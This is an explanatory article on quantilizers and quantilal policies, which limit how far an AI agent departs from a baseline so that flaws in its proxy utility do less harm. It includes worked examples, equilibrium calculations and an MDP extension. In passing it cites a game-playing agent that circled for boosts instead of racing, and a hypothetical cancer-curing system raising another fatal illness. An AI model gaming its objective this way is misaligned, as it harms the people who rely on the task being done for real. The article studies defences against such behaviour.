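# Quantilal decision rules under Knightian uncertainty, compared with maximin and Bayesian rules

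## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to weigh the value of each possible result by its probability and take the option with the highest average. Under Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, the agent has no single probability distribution to use, and theorists disagree about what it should do instead. Quantilal rules are a fairly recent proposal from AI safety research, much newer than maximin and Bayesian rules.

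Suppose a health ministry must choose a vaccination plan before winter. For years it has offered the vaccine to older people first, and it knows roughly what results to expect. Its model of how the infection spreads predicts that starting with schoolchildren would prevent far more hospital admissions, because children infect so many others. That prediction depends on the assumption that a vaccinated child stops passing the virus on, which nobody has tested for this year's vaccine. An official could assign the assumption a probability of 0.6, but she would have no argument against a colleague who preferred 0.2. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, includes the epidemiological models behind vaccination policy and the physical models behind climate policy among the places where planners face deep uncertainty.

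### Acts, states and utilities

The ministry's options are its acts. A state describes everything outside the ministry's control that affects the result, so an act and a state together determine the outcome. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Here it is the number of hospital admissions prevented, in hundreds, and the figures are made up.

| | Vaccine blocks transmission | Vaccine protects only the vaccinated |
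|---|---|---|
| Older people first | 50 | 40 |
| Schoolchildren first | 90 | 10 |

In the notation that the statistician Leonard Savage made standard, an act is a function f from states to outcomes. The act's outcome in state s is f(s), and the utility of that outcome is u(f(s)). If p(s) is the probability of state s, the expected utility of the act is the sum over all states of p(s) × u(f(s)). If the vaccine blocks transmission with probability p, starting with older people has expected utility 40 + 10p, and starting with schoolchildren has expected utility 10 + 80p. Starting with schoolchildren has the higher expected utility when p exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

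For each situation the agent may meet, a policy specifies which act the agent takes, or the probability that it takes each of several acts. The ministry's habit of putting older people first is its baseline policy.

Without p, the ministry cannot calculate the acts' expected utilities. Manski points out that when one act is better in one state and the other act is better in the other, a planner who does not know which state is actual cannot, as a matter of logic, maximise welfare. The planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose, and what counts as reasonable is disputed. Partial knowledge of p is sometimes enough to decide. If the ministry could defend the claim that p lies between 0.5 and 0.8, schoolchildren first would have the higher expected utility at every value in that range. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 would not settle the choice.

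### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. With risk, the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. An insurer can pool such cases and turn an unpredictable loss into a fairly steady cost. With uncertainty, the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of cases to pool. For example, a ministry that has seen no similar vaccines cannot estimate the chance that a new one blocks transmission by counting how many earlier ones did.

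Knight's own text gives less support to special decision rules than the phrase "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. He held that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct, and that the person expresses an estimate as odds and feels about it as about any other odds. That is close to what a Bayesian would recommend. But he also thought that sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when a whole fortune or a life is at stake, and that how often stakes of that size are likely to recur ought to affect how a person approaches any one of them.

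The modern usage is narrower and more formal. Manski, following the economist Daniel Ellsberg, uses "ambiguity" for situations in which the decision maker can list the possible states but places no probability distribution on them. He treats "deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms.

Savage would have denied that this leaves the agent stuck. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility under one particular probability distribution. On this view the ministry has a p after all, and its choices would reveal it. Manski objects that the theorem concerns consistency across hypothetical choices, not whether the probabilities are any good. A ministry could be perfectly consistent and still believe something absurd about its vaccine. The objection seems right, but it does not by itself produce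 a better rule, and a Bayesian can fairly ask how the ministry should decide without a probability.

### What may be unknown

The ministry could be ignorant in several ways. It may not know the current state, such as how many people already carry the virus. It may not know how the environment responds to its actions, such as how far infection falls after a given number of vaccinations. Or it may have the wrong measure of success. Counting hospital admissions, for example, leaves out lost school days and the effect of a failed campaign on public trust.

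Bradley (2017), in *Decision Making under Ambiguity*, calls these factual, option and evaluative uncertainty, and adds modal uncertainty, which concerns what contingencies there are. Mainstream Bayesian theory handles all of them with one probability function over states. The table above takes this approach when it lists "vaccine blocks transmission" as a state, although this is a fact about how the environment responds. One can do the same with utilities by having each state specify what is truly valuable. Bradley argues that such a reduction is not always possible or useful. Even when it is formally possible, the agent needs probabilities for many more states, and has even less basis for judging many of them.

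Mistaken utilities also deserve separate treatment because they do more harm when the agent pursuing them is more skilled. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. Better information about his surroundings would not have saved him, because the wish itself was wrong and the genie carried it out in full. In an abstract reprinted in *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor imagines an expected utility maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit here is a proxy utility, a usable stand-in that may overstate how good an outcome is. Quantilal rules began as a response to this problem, and they represent the overstatement as a hidden cost.

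### Guarantees and games

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can still use game theory to work out what it can guarantee. In a zero-sum game, two players choose without seeing each other's choice, and whatever one gains the other loses. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied penalty kicks in professional football as a zero-sum game. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's course slides, *Data*, simplify the game to two choices for each player. The entries in the payoff table are the kicker's chances of scoring.

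| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Kick right | 0.93 | 0.70 |

A kicker who always shoots left is guaranteed a 0.58 chance of scoring, since the keeper may always dive left. Always shooting right guarantees 0.70, the most that any fixed choice, or pure strategy, can guarantee.

A mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. If the kicker shoots left with probability x and the keeper dives left, the chance of a goal is 0.58x + 0.93(1 − x), which is 0.93 − 0.35x. If the keeper dives right, it is 0.70 + 0.25x. Raising x lowers the first and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at x = 23/60, or about 0.38. The chance of a goal is then about 0.796 wherever the keeper dives. The keeper can also keep the chance of a goal to about 0.796, whichever side the kicker picks, by diving left with probability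 5/12. These two strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two calculations always arrive at the same number. Let M be the table of payoffs to the first player, in any game with finitely many choices, and let x and y now stand for the two players' mixed strategies, written as lists of probabilities. Then

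max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy.

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Their common value is the value of the game. The equality can fail if the players use only pure strategies. In the penalty game, the kicker can then guarantee only 0.70, while the keeper can limit him only to 0.93. Mixed strategies make the two amounts equal.

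The kicker gains from randomising because the keeper has to commit before the draw. A keeper who could see the result of the draw would match the kick every time, and the kicker would score with probability 0.58x + 0.70(1 − x), which is never above 0.70. The gain also depends on the two kicks doing badly against different dives. In the vaccination table, both plans do worse when the vaccine fails to block transmission, so mixing them doesn't protect against that case. Vaccinating older people first guarantees 40, and any chance of vaccinating schoolchildren first instead lowers that guarantee.

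Penalty takers seem to play roughly as the theory requires. In a sample that Jackson and colleagues put at 1,417 kicks, Palacios-Huerta found that players won equally often with each of their strategies, to within statistical error, and that their choices were independent from one kick to the next. This is good evidence about experts in a contest they know well, against an opponent who wants to beat them, but it has no bearing on whether a ministry should treat the virus as such an opponent.

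For decisions under ambiguity, the adversary is a device for computing a guarantee, and the agent need not believe that one exists. If a mixed strategy secures expected utility v against an opponent who picks the most damaging state, it secures at least v in the actual state, provided that the state does not depend on the agent's random draw. If the environment can react to the draw, the benefit of mixing is lost. The guarantee is also only an average over the agent's randomness. For example, a penalty kicker who mixes perfectly still fails to score about one time in five.

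### Decisions in sequence

The ministry will choose again next month, in circumstances that this month's choice helped to bring about. The usual model for such problems is the finite Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

- a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions;
- a transition law T, where T(t | s, a) is the probability of moving to state t after taking action a in state s;
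- a reward R(s) for each state;
- a distribution ζ₀ over the starting state;
- a discount factor λ, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"State" has a slightly different meaning in an MDP than in Savage's scheme, where a state settles everything the agent does not control, once and for all. An MDP state describes the situation at one moment, such as "few infections" or "hospitals full", and the process moves from one state to another. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

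A run of the process passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and its utility is

U = (1 − λ) × [R(x₀) + λR(x₁) + λ²R(x₂) + …].

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1, so U is a weighted average of the rewards. With λ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. A policy π assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history of states. If the policy is stationary, this distribution depends only on the current state.

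When the agent knows T and R and can observe its state, it never needs to randomise, because some stationary policy with one fixed action per state is optimal. The difficulties return when the agent does not know T, or when R is a proxy that overstates the true reward in states the agent has seldom visited.

### Three rules, and a fourth with a similar name

A quantilal rule maximises the proxy utility minus a penalty that grows as the agent departs from its baseline policy. Maxmin expected utility ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. A Bayesian rule averages utility over the possible environments, weighting them by a single prior distribution that it updates as evidence comes in.

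Readers can easily confuse the quantilal rule with quantile maximisation, a different rule that Rostek (2010) axiomatised in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*. A quantile maximiser has probabilities for the states. It works out each act's distribution of utility and chooses the act with the highest τ-quantile, for some fixed τ between 0 and 1. For τ above 0, the τ-quantile is the smallest number z such that the act yields z or less with probability at least τ. The agent compares medians when τ = 0.5, and the lowest payoffs with positive probability when τ = 0. The τ = 0 case is the simplest form of maximin. Rostek distinguishes it from the maxmin rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which takes the minimum over expected utilities under different priors.

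Suppose the ministry did accept p = 0.7. Putting schoolchildren first has a median utility of 90, against 50 for putting older people first, so a median maximiser starts with schoolchildren. An agent with τ = 0.2 compares the 0.2-quantiles, 10 and 40, and starts with older people. If the 10 in the table were −10,000, the median for schoolchildren first would still be 90, and the median maximiser would make the same choice. Rostek regards this insensitivity to extreme values as an attraction, and it may well be one for data with fat tails and outliers. But it is a poor fit for an agent that distrusts its own utility function and mainly fears a rare loss of unknown size.

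The quantile in "quantilal" is a quantile of actions, not of reward. A quantilizer, the original agent of this type, ranks its baseline's possible actions by proxy utility and draws one at random from the best fraction q. Both kinds of quantile now appear in work on MDPs, so the meaning will not always be clear from context. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns to maximise the τ-quantile of total reward in an MDP with a fixed number of steps. A quantilal policy for the same process would maximise expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the baseline.

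## The quantilal rule for a single choice

People usually adopt a proxy utility because it has roughly tracked what they wanted over the things they ordinarily do. That record is no help once an agent searches far outside the ordinary range. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It drove round a small circle to hit the same boost over and over instead of completing the race. The score is probably a fair measure of how well human players race, because they are mostly trying to reach the finish. Few of them would have tried the circle, so nobody had much reason to ask whether the score was still a good measure there.

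The case for the quantilal rule starts from this difference. Suppose the agent knows a baseline, such as the distribution of choices that people make. If the proxy greatly overstated the value of common choices in the baseline, those choices would be causing a lot of harm that the proxy misses, and the people living with it would probably have noticed. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, compares whoever writes the utility function to a teacher, who may forget to mention some possible failures but ought not to leave out the mistakes she often makes herself. In Carey's version, anything the designer leaves out of the utility function has to be present in the designer's demonstrations.

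The agent has a bound on the baseline's average hidden cost but no other information about which actions carry that cost. A rare action could be very costly: if the baseline takes it one time in a million, it can have a hidden cost of a million and still add only 1 to the average. An earlier forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, applies similar reasoning to classifiers, where the training examples seem to define a domain in which people judge confidently and the edge cases lie outside it. However, the agent can control how much more often than the baseline it takes any particular action.

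### Taylor's quantilizer

A q-quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, draws at random from the best fraction q of its baseline's actions. The fraction is measured by the baseline's probability, not by the number of actions, and the actions in it keep their relative probabilities. With q = 1, the quantilizer follows the baseline. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the best action the baseline ever takes.

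If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets whatever probability is left over. For example, with ten equally likely actions and q = 0.35, the top three each get probability 0.1/0.35, or about 0.286, and the fourth gets the remaining 0.143.

MIRI gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer. It might discover that it can lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of another terminal illness, and that plan might score very highly under an imperfect utility function. People hardly ever do such things, so a quantilizer with a human baseline would hardly ever do them either. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its baseline, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

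MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer has no reason to reject a plan to build a maximiser and hand decisions over to it, since that plan may be good enough. A quantilizer is less likely to choose such a plan, because high utility alone doesn't qualify an action. If the baseline almost never hands decisions over to a maximiser, the quantilizer rarely will, however much proxy utility the maximiser would produce.

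### A limit on cost, whatever the costs are

Write ζ(a) for the probability that the baseline takes action a, and ξ(a) for the probability that the agent takes it. E_ζ and E_ξ are the averages under these two distributions. Taylor's requirement is that, for every function C that gives each action a non-negative cost,

E_ξ[C] ≤ (1/q) × E_ζ[C].

The agent doesn't know which actions are costly, so the limit has to hold for every possible cost function C. This is equivalent to one condition per action. If C puts a cost of 1 on a single action a and 0 on every other action, the limit becomes ξ(a) ≤ ζ(a)/q. Conversely, if this inequality holds for every action, multiplying each one by C(a) and adding them up gives the limit for any C. So the limit holds for every C exactly when the maximum ratio, the largest value of ξ(a)/ζ(a), is at most 1/q.

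To maximize expected proxy utility under these caps, an agent should give the best action its full ζ(a)/q, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. This is what a q-quantilizer does. Under any other strategy, some action a would be below its cap while a worse action b had positive probability, so the agent could raise its expected utility by moving a little probability from b to a without breaking any cap.

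By Taylor's optimality theorem, if all the agent knows about the true cost is that the baseline's expected loss is bounded, no method gets more reward than quantilizing for the same limit on worst-case expected cost. A commenter in the discussion thread *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem a more important part of her work than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

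### The game against an adversary

The limit on cost does not tell the agent which q to use. Whether ten times the baseline's cost is acceptable depends on how large that cost is and on how much utility the agent gets in return. *When to use quantilization* credits the researcher Vanessa Kosoy with the argument that Taylor's theorems also give the best lower bound on true utility, which is what the agent cares about in the end. In this form the agent solves

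max over ξ of min over C of E_ξ[U − ηC],

where C(a) is never negative and E_ζ[C] ≤ 1. This is a zero-sum game of the kind in the penalty-kick example. The agent chooses a mixed strategy ξ. An adversary chooses the hidden costs, subject to the assumption that the baseline incurs a cost of at most 1 on average. The penalty weight η converts hidden cost into utility.

For a given ξ, it is easy to work out the worst the adversary can do. Let m be the maximum ratio of ξ to the baseline. Then

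E_ξ[C] = Σ ξ(a)C(a) = Σ [ξ(a)/ζ(a)] × ζ(a)C(a) ≤ m × Σ ζ(a)C(a) ≤ m.

The adversary can also reach m. It finds the action whose ratio is largest, gives that action a cost of 1/ζ(a), and gives every other action a cost of zero. The baseline's average cost is then exactly 1, and the agent's is m. So the lowest value of E_ξ[U − ηC] is

E_ξ[U] − η × max over a of ξ(a)/ζ(a).

This calculation assumes that the agent only takes actions the baseline sometimes takes. If ζ(a) = 0 and ξ(a) > 0, the adversary can raise the cost of a without limit, because a adds nothing to the baseline's average cost. The guarantee then falls to minus infinity, a result Carey restates as part of Taylor's optimality theorem. The quantilal rule can therefore only redistribute probability among actions the baseline already takes, which is quite a severe limit for the health ministry in the vaccination example. If the ministry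 has always offered the vaccine to older people first, its baseline contains only that action, so it must continue to do so under the rule.

The penalty depends on ξ only through m. For any fixed m, the agent should get the most proxy utility it can, and by the argument about caps it does so by quantilizing with q = 1/m. The whole problem reduces to a search over the single number q for the largest value of

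(average U over the top fraction q) − η/q.

A smaller q raises the average and also the penalty.

Carey's restatement of Taylor's guarantee contains the same expression, but writes k instead of η for the baseline's average hidden cost in units of utility. The q-quantilizer's expected true utility is at least the value of this expression. For any other strategy with a maximum ratio of 1/q, some permitted cost function keeps expected true utility at or below that value. Both results require a known upper limit on how far the proxy can understate an action's true utility. In this game the limit is zero because costs are never negative.

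### Ten actions

Suppose the ministry's regional offices have together used ten vaccination plans, all equally often. The ministry's model gives the plans proxy utilities of 1, 2, ..., 10. Let η = 0.9. If the ministry chooses at random among the top few plans, the guarantees are as follows.

| Plans kept | q | Average U | Penalty 0.9/q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
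| Top 2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Top 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Top 4 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Top 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Top 6 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Top 8 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 1.125 | 5.375 |
| All 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The quantilal rule gives each of the top four plans a probability of 1/4 and guarantees 6.25. A maximiser, which takes the plan with U = 10, guarantees only 1. Following the baseline guarantees 4.6.

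The guarantee is highest when the first four plans are kept. With k plans kept, it is the sum of their utilities, minus 9, divided by k, so adding a plan raises the guarantee exactly when the plan's utility is above the current guarantee. With three plans the guarantee is 6, so adding the plan with U = 7 raises it. With four it is 6.25, so adding the next plan, with U = 6, would lower it. Keeping part of a plan doesn't help either, because the guarantee either only rises or only falls between one whole number of plans and the next.

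In other words, the rule keeps an action exactly when its proxy utility is above the value of the game. (If an action's utility exactly equals the value, the agent can keep it or drop it without changing the guarantee.) This holds for any finite baseline, and it gives a direct way to find the quantilal value. Call it v. It is the number for which

Σ ζ(a) × max(U(a) − v, 0) = η.

In the example, the top four plans exceed 6.25 by 3.75, 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75. These add up to 9, and a tenth of that is 0.9, as required.

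The same four numbers give the adversary's equilibrium strategy, which is to make the proxy overstate each plan's value by the amount U exceeds 6.25. Dividing these amounts by η gives the hidden costs.

| Proxy utility U | Overstatement | Hidden cost C | U − ηC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.75 | 4.17 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 6.25 |
| 6 or less | 0 | 0 | U |

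The costs add up to 10, so their average under the baseline is 1, the most the adversary is allowed. No plan is worth more than 6.25 against these costs, so no strategy can get the agent more than that. Mixing the top four plans evenly guarantees the agent at least 6.25 against any permitted costs. This mixture and the adversary's costs therefore form an equilibrium.

These costs make the agent indifferent among the top plans, just as the goalkeeper's 5/12 makes the kicker indifferent in the penalty game. The adversary could also hold the mixture to 6.25 by putting its entire budget, a cost of 10, on the plan with U = 10. But an agent that knew this would choose the plan with U = 9 instead and get 9. The concentrated cost is therefore a best reply to the mixture but not an equilibrium strategy.

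The example still shows what the guarantees mean. Suppose the model is right about nine of the plans, but the plan it scores at 10 is really worth 1. The maximiser gets 1. The baseline averages (1 + 2 + … + 9 + 1)/10, or 4.6. The quantilal mixture averages (7 + 8 + 9 + 1)/4, or 6.25. Each gets exactly its guarantee. If the overstated plan were one of the bottom six, the mixture would average 8.5 and the maximiser would get 10, so the maximiser does better whenever its chosen plan is sound. The quantilal agent's guarantee, like the penalty kicker's, is only an average, so in the bad case the agent has a one in four chance of drawing the plan worth 1.

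### One frontier, two ways to pick a point on it

Both forms of the rule trade proxy utility against worst-case cost. This trade-off can be plotted with each strategy's maximum ratio on the horizontal axis and its expected proxy utility on the vertical axis. A strategy is on the frontier if every strategy with higher expected proxy utility also has a higher maximum ratio. With a limit on cost, the agent fixes a maximum ratio and chooses the strategy with the highest expected proxy utility at that ratio. With a penalty, it chooses the point where a line of slope η just touches the frontier from above.

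A solution to the penalised problem also solves the constrained one when the limit is set at that solution's maximum ratio, because any strategy with more proxy utility and no higher ratio would also do better under the penalty. The converse holds wherever the limit reduces the proxy utility the agent can achieve, because the frontier is concave. If the agent tosses a fair coin between two strategies, its utility is the average of theirs, and its maximum ratio is at most the average of theirs. The frontier therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and a line with a suitable slope touches it wherever the limit binds. *When to use quantilization* attributes to Kosoy the observation that quantilizing with different maximum ratios traces out this whole frontier.

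In the ten-plan example, going from the top five plans to the top four raises average utility from 8 to 8.5 and the maximum ratio from 2 to 2.5, a slope of 1. Going from four plans to three adds another 0.5 to average utility but raises the ratio from 2.5 to 3.33, a slope of 0.6. The penalised rule therefore selects the top four for every η between 0.6 and 1, so the ministry does not need to know η very precisely. At η = 1, four plans and five plans both guarantee 6, as does every share in between. The only real difference between the two forms is that the penalised rule ranks these options equally, while a limit on cost would still select one of them.

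The ministry should take the top plan if η is below 0.1 and follow the baseline if η is 4.5 or more. *When to use quantilization* suggests more generally that imitating the baseline is best unless some fairly common set of actions does substantially better than the rest. This is a reasonable guide, but it slightly overstates the case for exact imitation, because it is best to drop any action whose proxy utility is below the quantilal value, even if the remaining actions are only a little better on average. Full imitation is optimal only when η is at least as large as the gap between the baseline's average utility and its worst action's utility. A baseline that includes even one action with very low proxy utility will usually not meet this condition. If the proxy gives every action the same utility, the gap is zero and there is nothing to gain by leaving the baseline.

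### Where the penalty weight comes from

So far η has been a number that someone supplies. There is a natural choice that ties it to the true utility function, written U*. The proxy overstates action a by max(U(a) − U*(a), 0), which is zero when the proxy is accurate or too low. Let η be the average of this overstatement under the baseline:

η = E_ζ[max(U − U*, 0)].

Then let the hidden cost C be the overstatement divided by η. Its average under the baseline is 1 by construction, so the adversary could have chosen it. With this cost, U − ηC equals U minus the overstatement, which is the smaller of U and U* and so never exceeds U*. Any minimum the agent guarantees for the expected value of U − ηC in the game is therefore also guaranteed for expected true utility. With η = 0.9, the ministry would be assuming that its model overstates a plan's value by 0.9 on average across the plans its offices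 actually use. If that is right, the mixture of the top four plans has an expected true utility of at least 6.25.

The agent doesn't need to know the real average exactly, because any η at or above it gives a valid bound. Setting η above the average weakens the bound and may lead to a more cautious strategy. If η is below the average, the bound can fail.

To estimate η, the ministry could compare its model's predictions for past campaigns with what happened. This is an attractive feature of the rule, because the ministry has to assess only plans already in use rather than every plan anyone might think of. But it needs some way to observe true utility after the fact, and a short record can mislead. If one campaign in ten thousand ends in a disaster that the proxy ignores, a few decades of data will almost certainly not contain it, and the estimate of η will be too low by the disaster's contribution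 to the average. The claim that people would have noticed a harmful baseline is therefore much stronger for frequent, moderate harms than for rare, enormous ones.

### The option of doing nothing

An early version of the argument also lets the agent decline to act, which has a known true utility of zero. The agent makes a slightly different assumption about its proxy, namely that the average absolute error under the baseline is at most k. This allows the proxy to be too low as well as too high. An adversary would never make it too low, since that only helps the agent and uses up some of the allowed error. The game is then the same as before, with k in place of η.

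Suppose the agent acts with probability α and, when it acts, follows the strategy ξ. Its guarantee is α times the guarantee of ξ. If the best available guarantee is positive, the agent should set α = 1 and quantilize. If it is negative, the agent should set α = 0. If it is zero, every value of α gives the same guarantee.

With the ten plans, the ministry should act as long as η is below 5.5. By that point it is already following the baseline, whose guarantee is 5.5 − η. An agent that considered only the top plan would have to stop at η = 1, where its guarantee, 10 − 10η, reaches zero. So for values of η between 1 and 5.5, the ministry has a positive guarantee only if it spreads its choice over more plans. The calculation assumes that inaction is safe. This may be roughly true for a trading program that can keep its money in the bank. But a ministry that cancels its vaccination campaign has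 taken an action like any other, possibly one its baseline has never included.

### Why the maximum ratio

Penalising the single largest ratio may seem harsh, and other ways of keeping an agent near a baseline are more common. *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. Developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's own choices, of the logarithm of ξ(a)/ζ(a).

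KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it can be small even when the ratio for one action is very large. Suppose the baseline takes some action one time in a million, and an agent follows the baseline 99% of the time and takes that action the other 1%. The agent's KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.08, while the even mixture of the top four plans has a divergence of about 0.92. Yet the agent multiplies the worst-case hidden cost by about 10,000, compared with 2.5 for the mixture.

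KL penalties are still appropriate for an agent with stronger information about hidden costs. For any cost function, E_ξ[C] is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of E_ζ[e^C]. If the agent knows that the baseline average of e^C is small, and not merely the average of C, this rules out very high costs on rare actions, and limiting the KL divergence is enough to control the remaining expected cost. The quantilal rule is for an agent that knows only the baseline average of C.

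Another common way to keep the agent near the baseline is to add a bonus for actions that the baseline often takes, then choose the action with the highest total. Carey and *When to use quantilization* both object that such an agent still ends up on one fixed action. When there is a continuum of actions, each has a baseline probability of zero and the possible loss has no limit. The same problem appears on a small scale with the ten plans, which are equally common and so get the same bonus. However large that bonus is, the agent picks the plan with U = 10 and guarantees 1.

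An agent that takes the best of N draws from the baseline respects a cap. It chooses any given action at most N times as often as the baseline does, because the action has to be among the draws. But it allocates probability less effectively than a quantilizer. With the ten plans and η = 0.9, the best choice of N is 3, which gives an average proxy utility of 7.975 and a maximum ratio of 2.71. The resulting guarantee is about 5.54, while the quantilal mixture guarantees 6.25.

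An agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a large number of actions from the baseline, ranking them by proxy utility, and picking one at random from the top fraction q. It needs to be able to sample from the baseline, but it doesn't need to know the baseline probability ζ(a) of any particular action. The smaller q is, the more draws the agent needs. With q = 0.4 it needs to evaluate perhaps a few dozen actions, but with q equal to one millionth it would need many millions, and would have to find its actions by some kind of search instead.

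## Quantilal policies for decisions in sequence

The health ministry's plan for a whole winter is a policy that covers a choice every month. If the quantilal rule treats each policy as a single action with its own hidden cost, the adversary can attach a cost to any complete course of events, and over many steps almost every course of events is rare under the baseline. Suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin at each of 20 steps to decide whether to turn left or right. Any particular sequence of turns has a probability of about one in a million. An agent that always turns left makes one of those sequences certain, so its worst-case hidden cost is about a million times the baseline's, even if turning left is ordinary at every step.

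Kosoy (2018) avoids this in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* by working with a finite MDP in which the hidden cost depends only on the current state. If the state in the coin example records just the last turn, the agent that always turns left is always in a state where the baseline spends half its time, so it can at most double the hidden cost. Taylor had already studied a simpler case, a series of independent games whose utilities and costs add up.

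### Hidden costs on states

The agent knows everything that defines the MDP: the states, the actions, the transition law T, the reward R, the starting distribution ζ₀ and the discount factor λ. It does not know the function P, which gives each state a non-negative hidden cost. Hidden costs add up over a run in the same way as rewards:

C = (1 − λ) × [P(x₀) + λP(x₁) + λ²P(x₂) + …].

The agent assumes that the average of C under the baseline policy σ is at most 1. A quantilal policy solves

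max over π of min over P of E_π[U − ηC],

where the adversary may choose any P that meets this condition. As in the single choice, there is a natural value for η, namely the discounted average amount by which R overstates the true reward when the agent follows the baseline. The value of the game is then a guarantee on expected true utility.

The Knightian uncertainty in this model is only about the hidden costs, P. The agent has no probability distribution over the possible costs, but it knows the transition probabilities, T, exactly. This uncertainty is narrower than in the single choice, where a wrong prediction of a plan's outcome could also count as overstated utility. Here the agent may be wrong only about how good a state is. A ministry that doesn't know whether its vaccine blocks transmission is uncertain about T, and a quantilal policy for a known MDP gives it no guarantee about that.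 Kosoy listed unknown transitions, and the traps they may contain, as subjects for future work.

### Time spent in each state

The occupancy distribution Z_π is the discounted share of time that policy π spends in each state:

Z_π(s) = (1 − λ) × [Pr(x₀ = s) + λPr(x₁ = s) + λ²Pr(x₂ = s) + …].

For example, let λ = 0.9 and suppose infections are few for the first two months and the hospitals are full from then on. The occupancy of "few infections" is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and that of "hospitals full" is 0.81. Equivalently, Z_π(s) is the probability that the process is in state s at a random time, where time n has probability (1 − λ)λⁿ.

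The expected utility of π is the sum of Z_π(s)R(s) over all states, and its expected hidden cost is the sum of Z_π(s)P(s). States have therefore taken the place that actions had in the single choice, and the same argument gives the worst case. If m is the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s), the adversary can raise the policy's expected hidden cost to m and no further. A quantilal policy therefore maximises

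E_Z[R] − η × exp D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_σ),

where E_Z[R] is the average reward under Z_π. D∞ is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which is the logarithm of m, so the second term is just η times m. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. A short post, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, proposes penalties from this family as compromises between imitating a baseline and maximising a score, with the quantilizer as one member.

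A policy that ever visits a state the baseline never visits has a guarantee of minus infinity. Following the baseline guarantees the baseline's expected reward minus η, so the quantilal value is always finite.

The agent can choose only a policy, and the transition law determines which occupancy distributions the available policies produce. If the agent could instead choose any occupancy distribution, it would quantilize over states by drawing from the best fraction of those the baseline visits.

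### An example with three states

Suppose an agent makes one choice and is rewarded only for the state it reaches. Action a leads to state A and action b to state B. Action c leads to A or C with equal probability. The rewards of A, B and C are 0, 4 and 10. The baseline plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and η = 1.

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Expected reward | Maximum ratio | Guarantee |
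|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Always c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| b and c equally | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The even mixture of b and c is the quantilal policy. To check this, let the adversary put hidden costs of 0, 2 and 6 on A, B and C. Their average under the baseline is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1, so the adversary may use them. Action b is then worth 4 − 2 = 2. Action c is also worth 2, because it leads half the time to A, worth 0, and half the time to C, worth 10 − 6 = 4. Action a is worth 0. No policy gets more than 2 against these costs, so none has a better guarantee than the even mixture, which gets at least 2 against any costs the adversary may use.

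The quantilal policy reaches A, the worst state, a quarter of the time. A quantilizer that could pick states directly would drop A and draw from the best 30% of the baseline's states, choosing B two-thirds of the time and C one-third. Its average reward would be 6 and its maximum ratio 3.33, so it would guarantee 2.67. No policy can produce this distribution, because the agent has to play c two-thirds of the time to reach C a third of the time, and playing c that often also takes it to A a third of the time.

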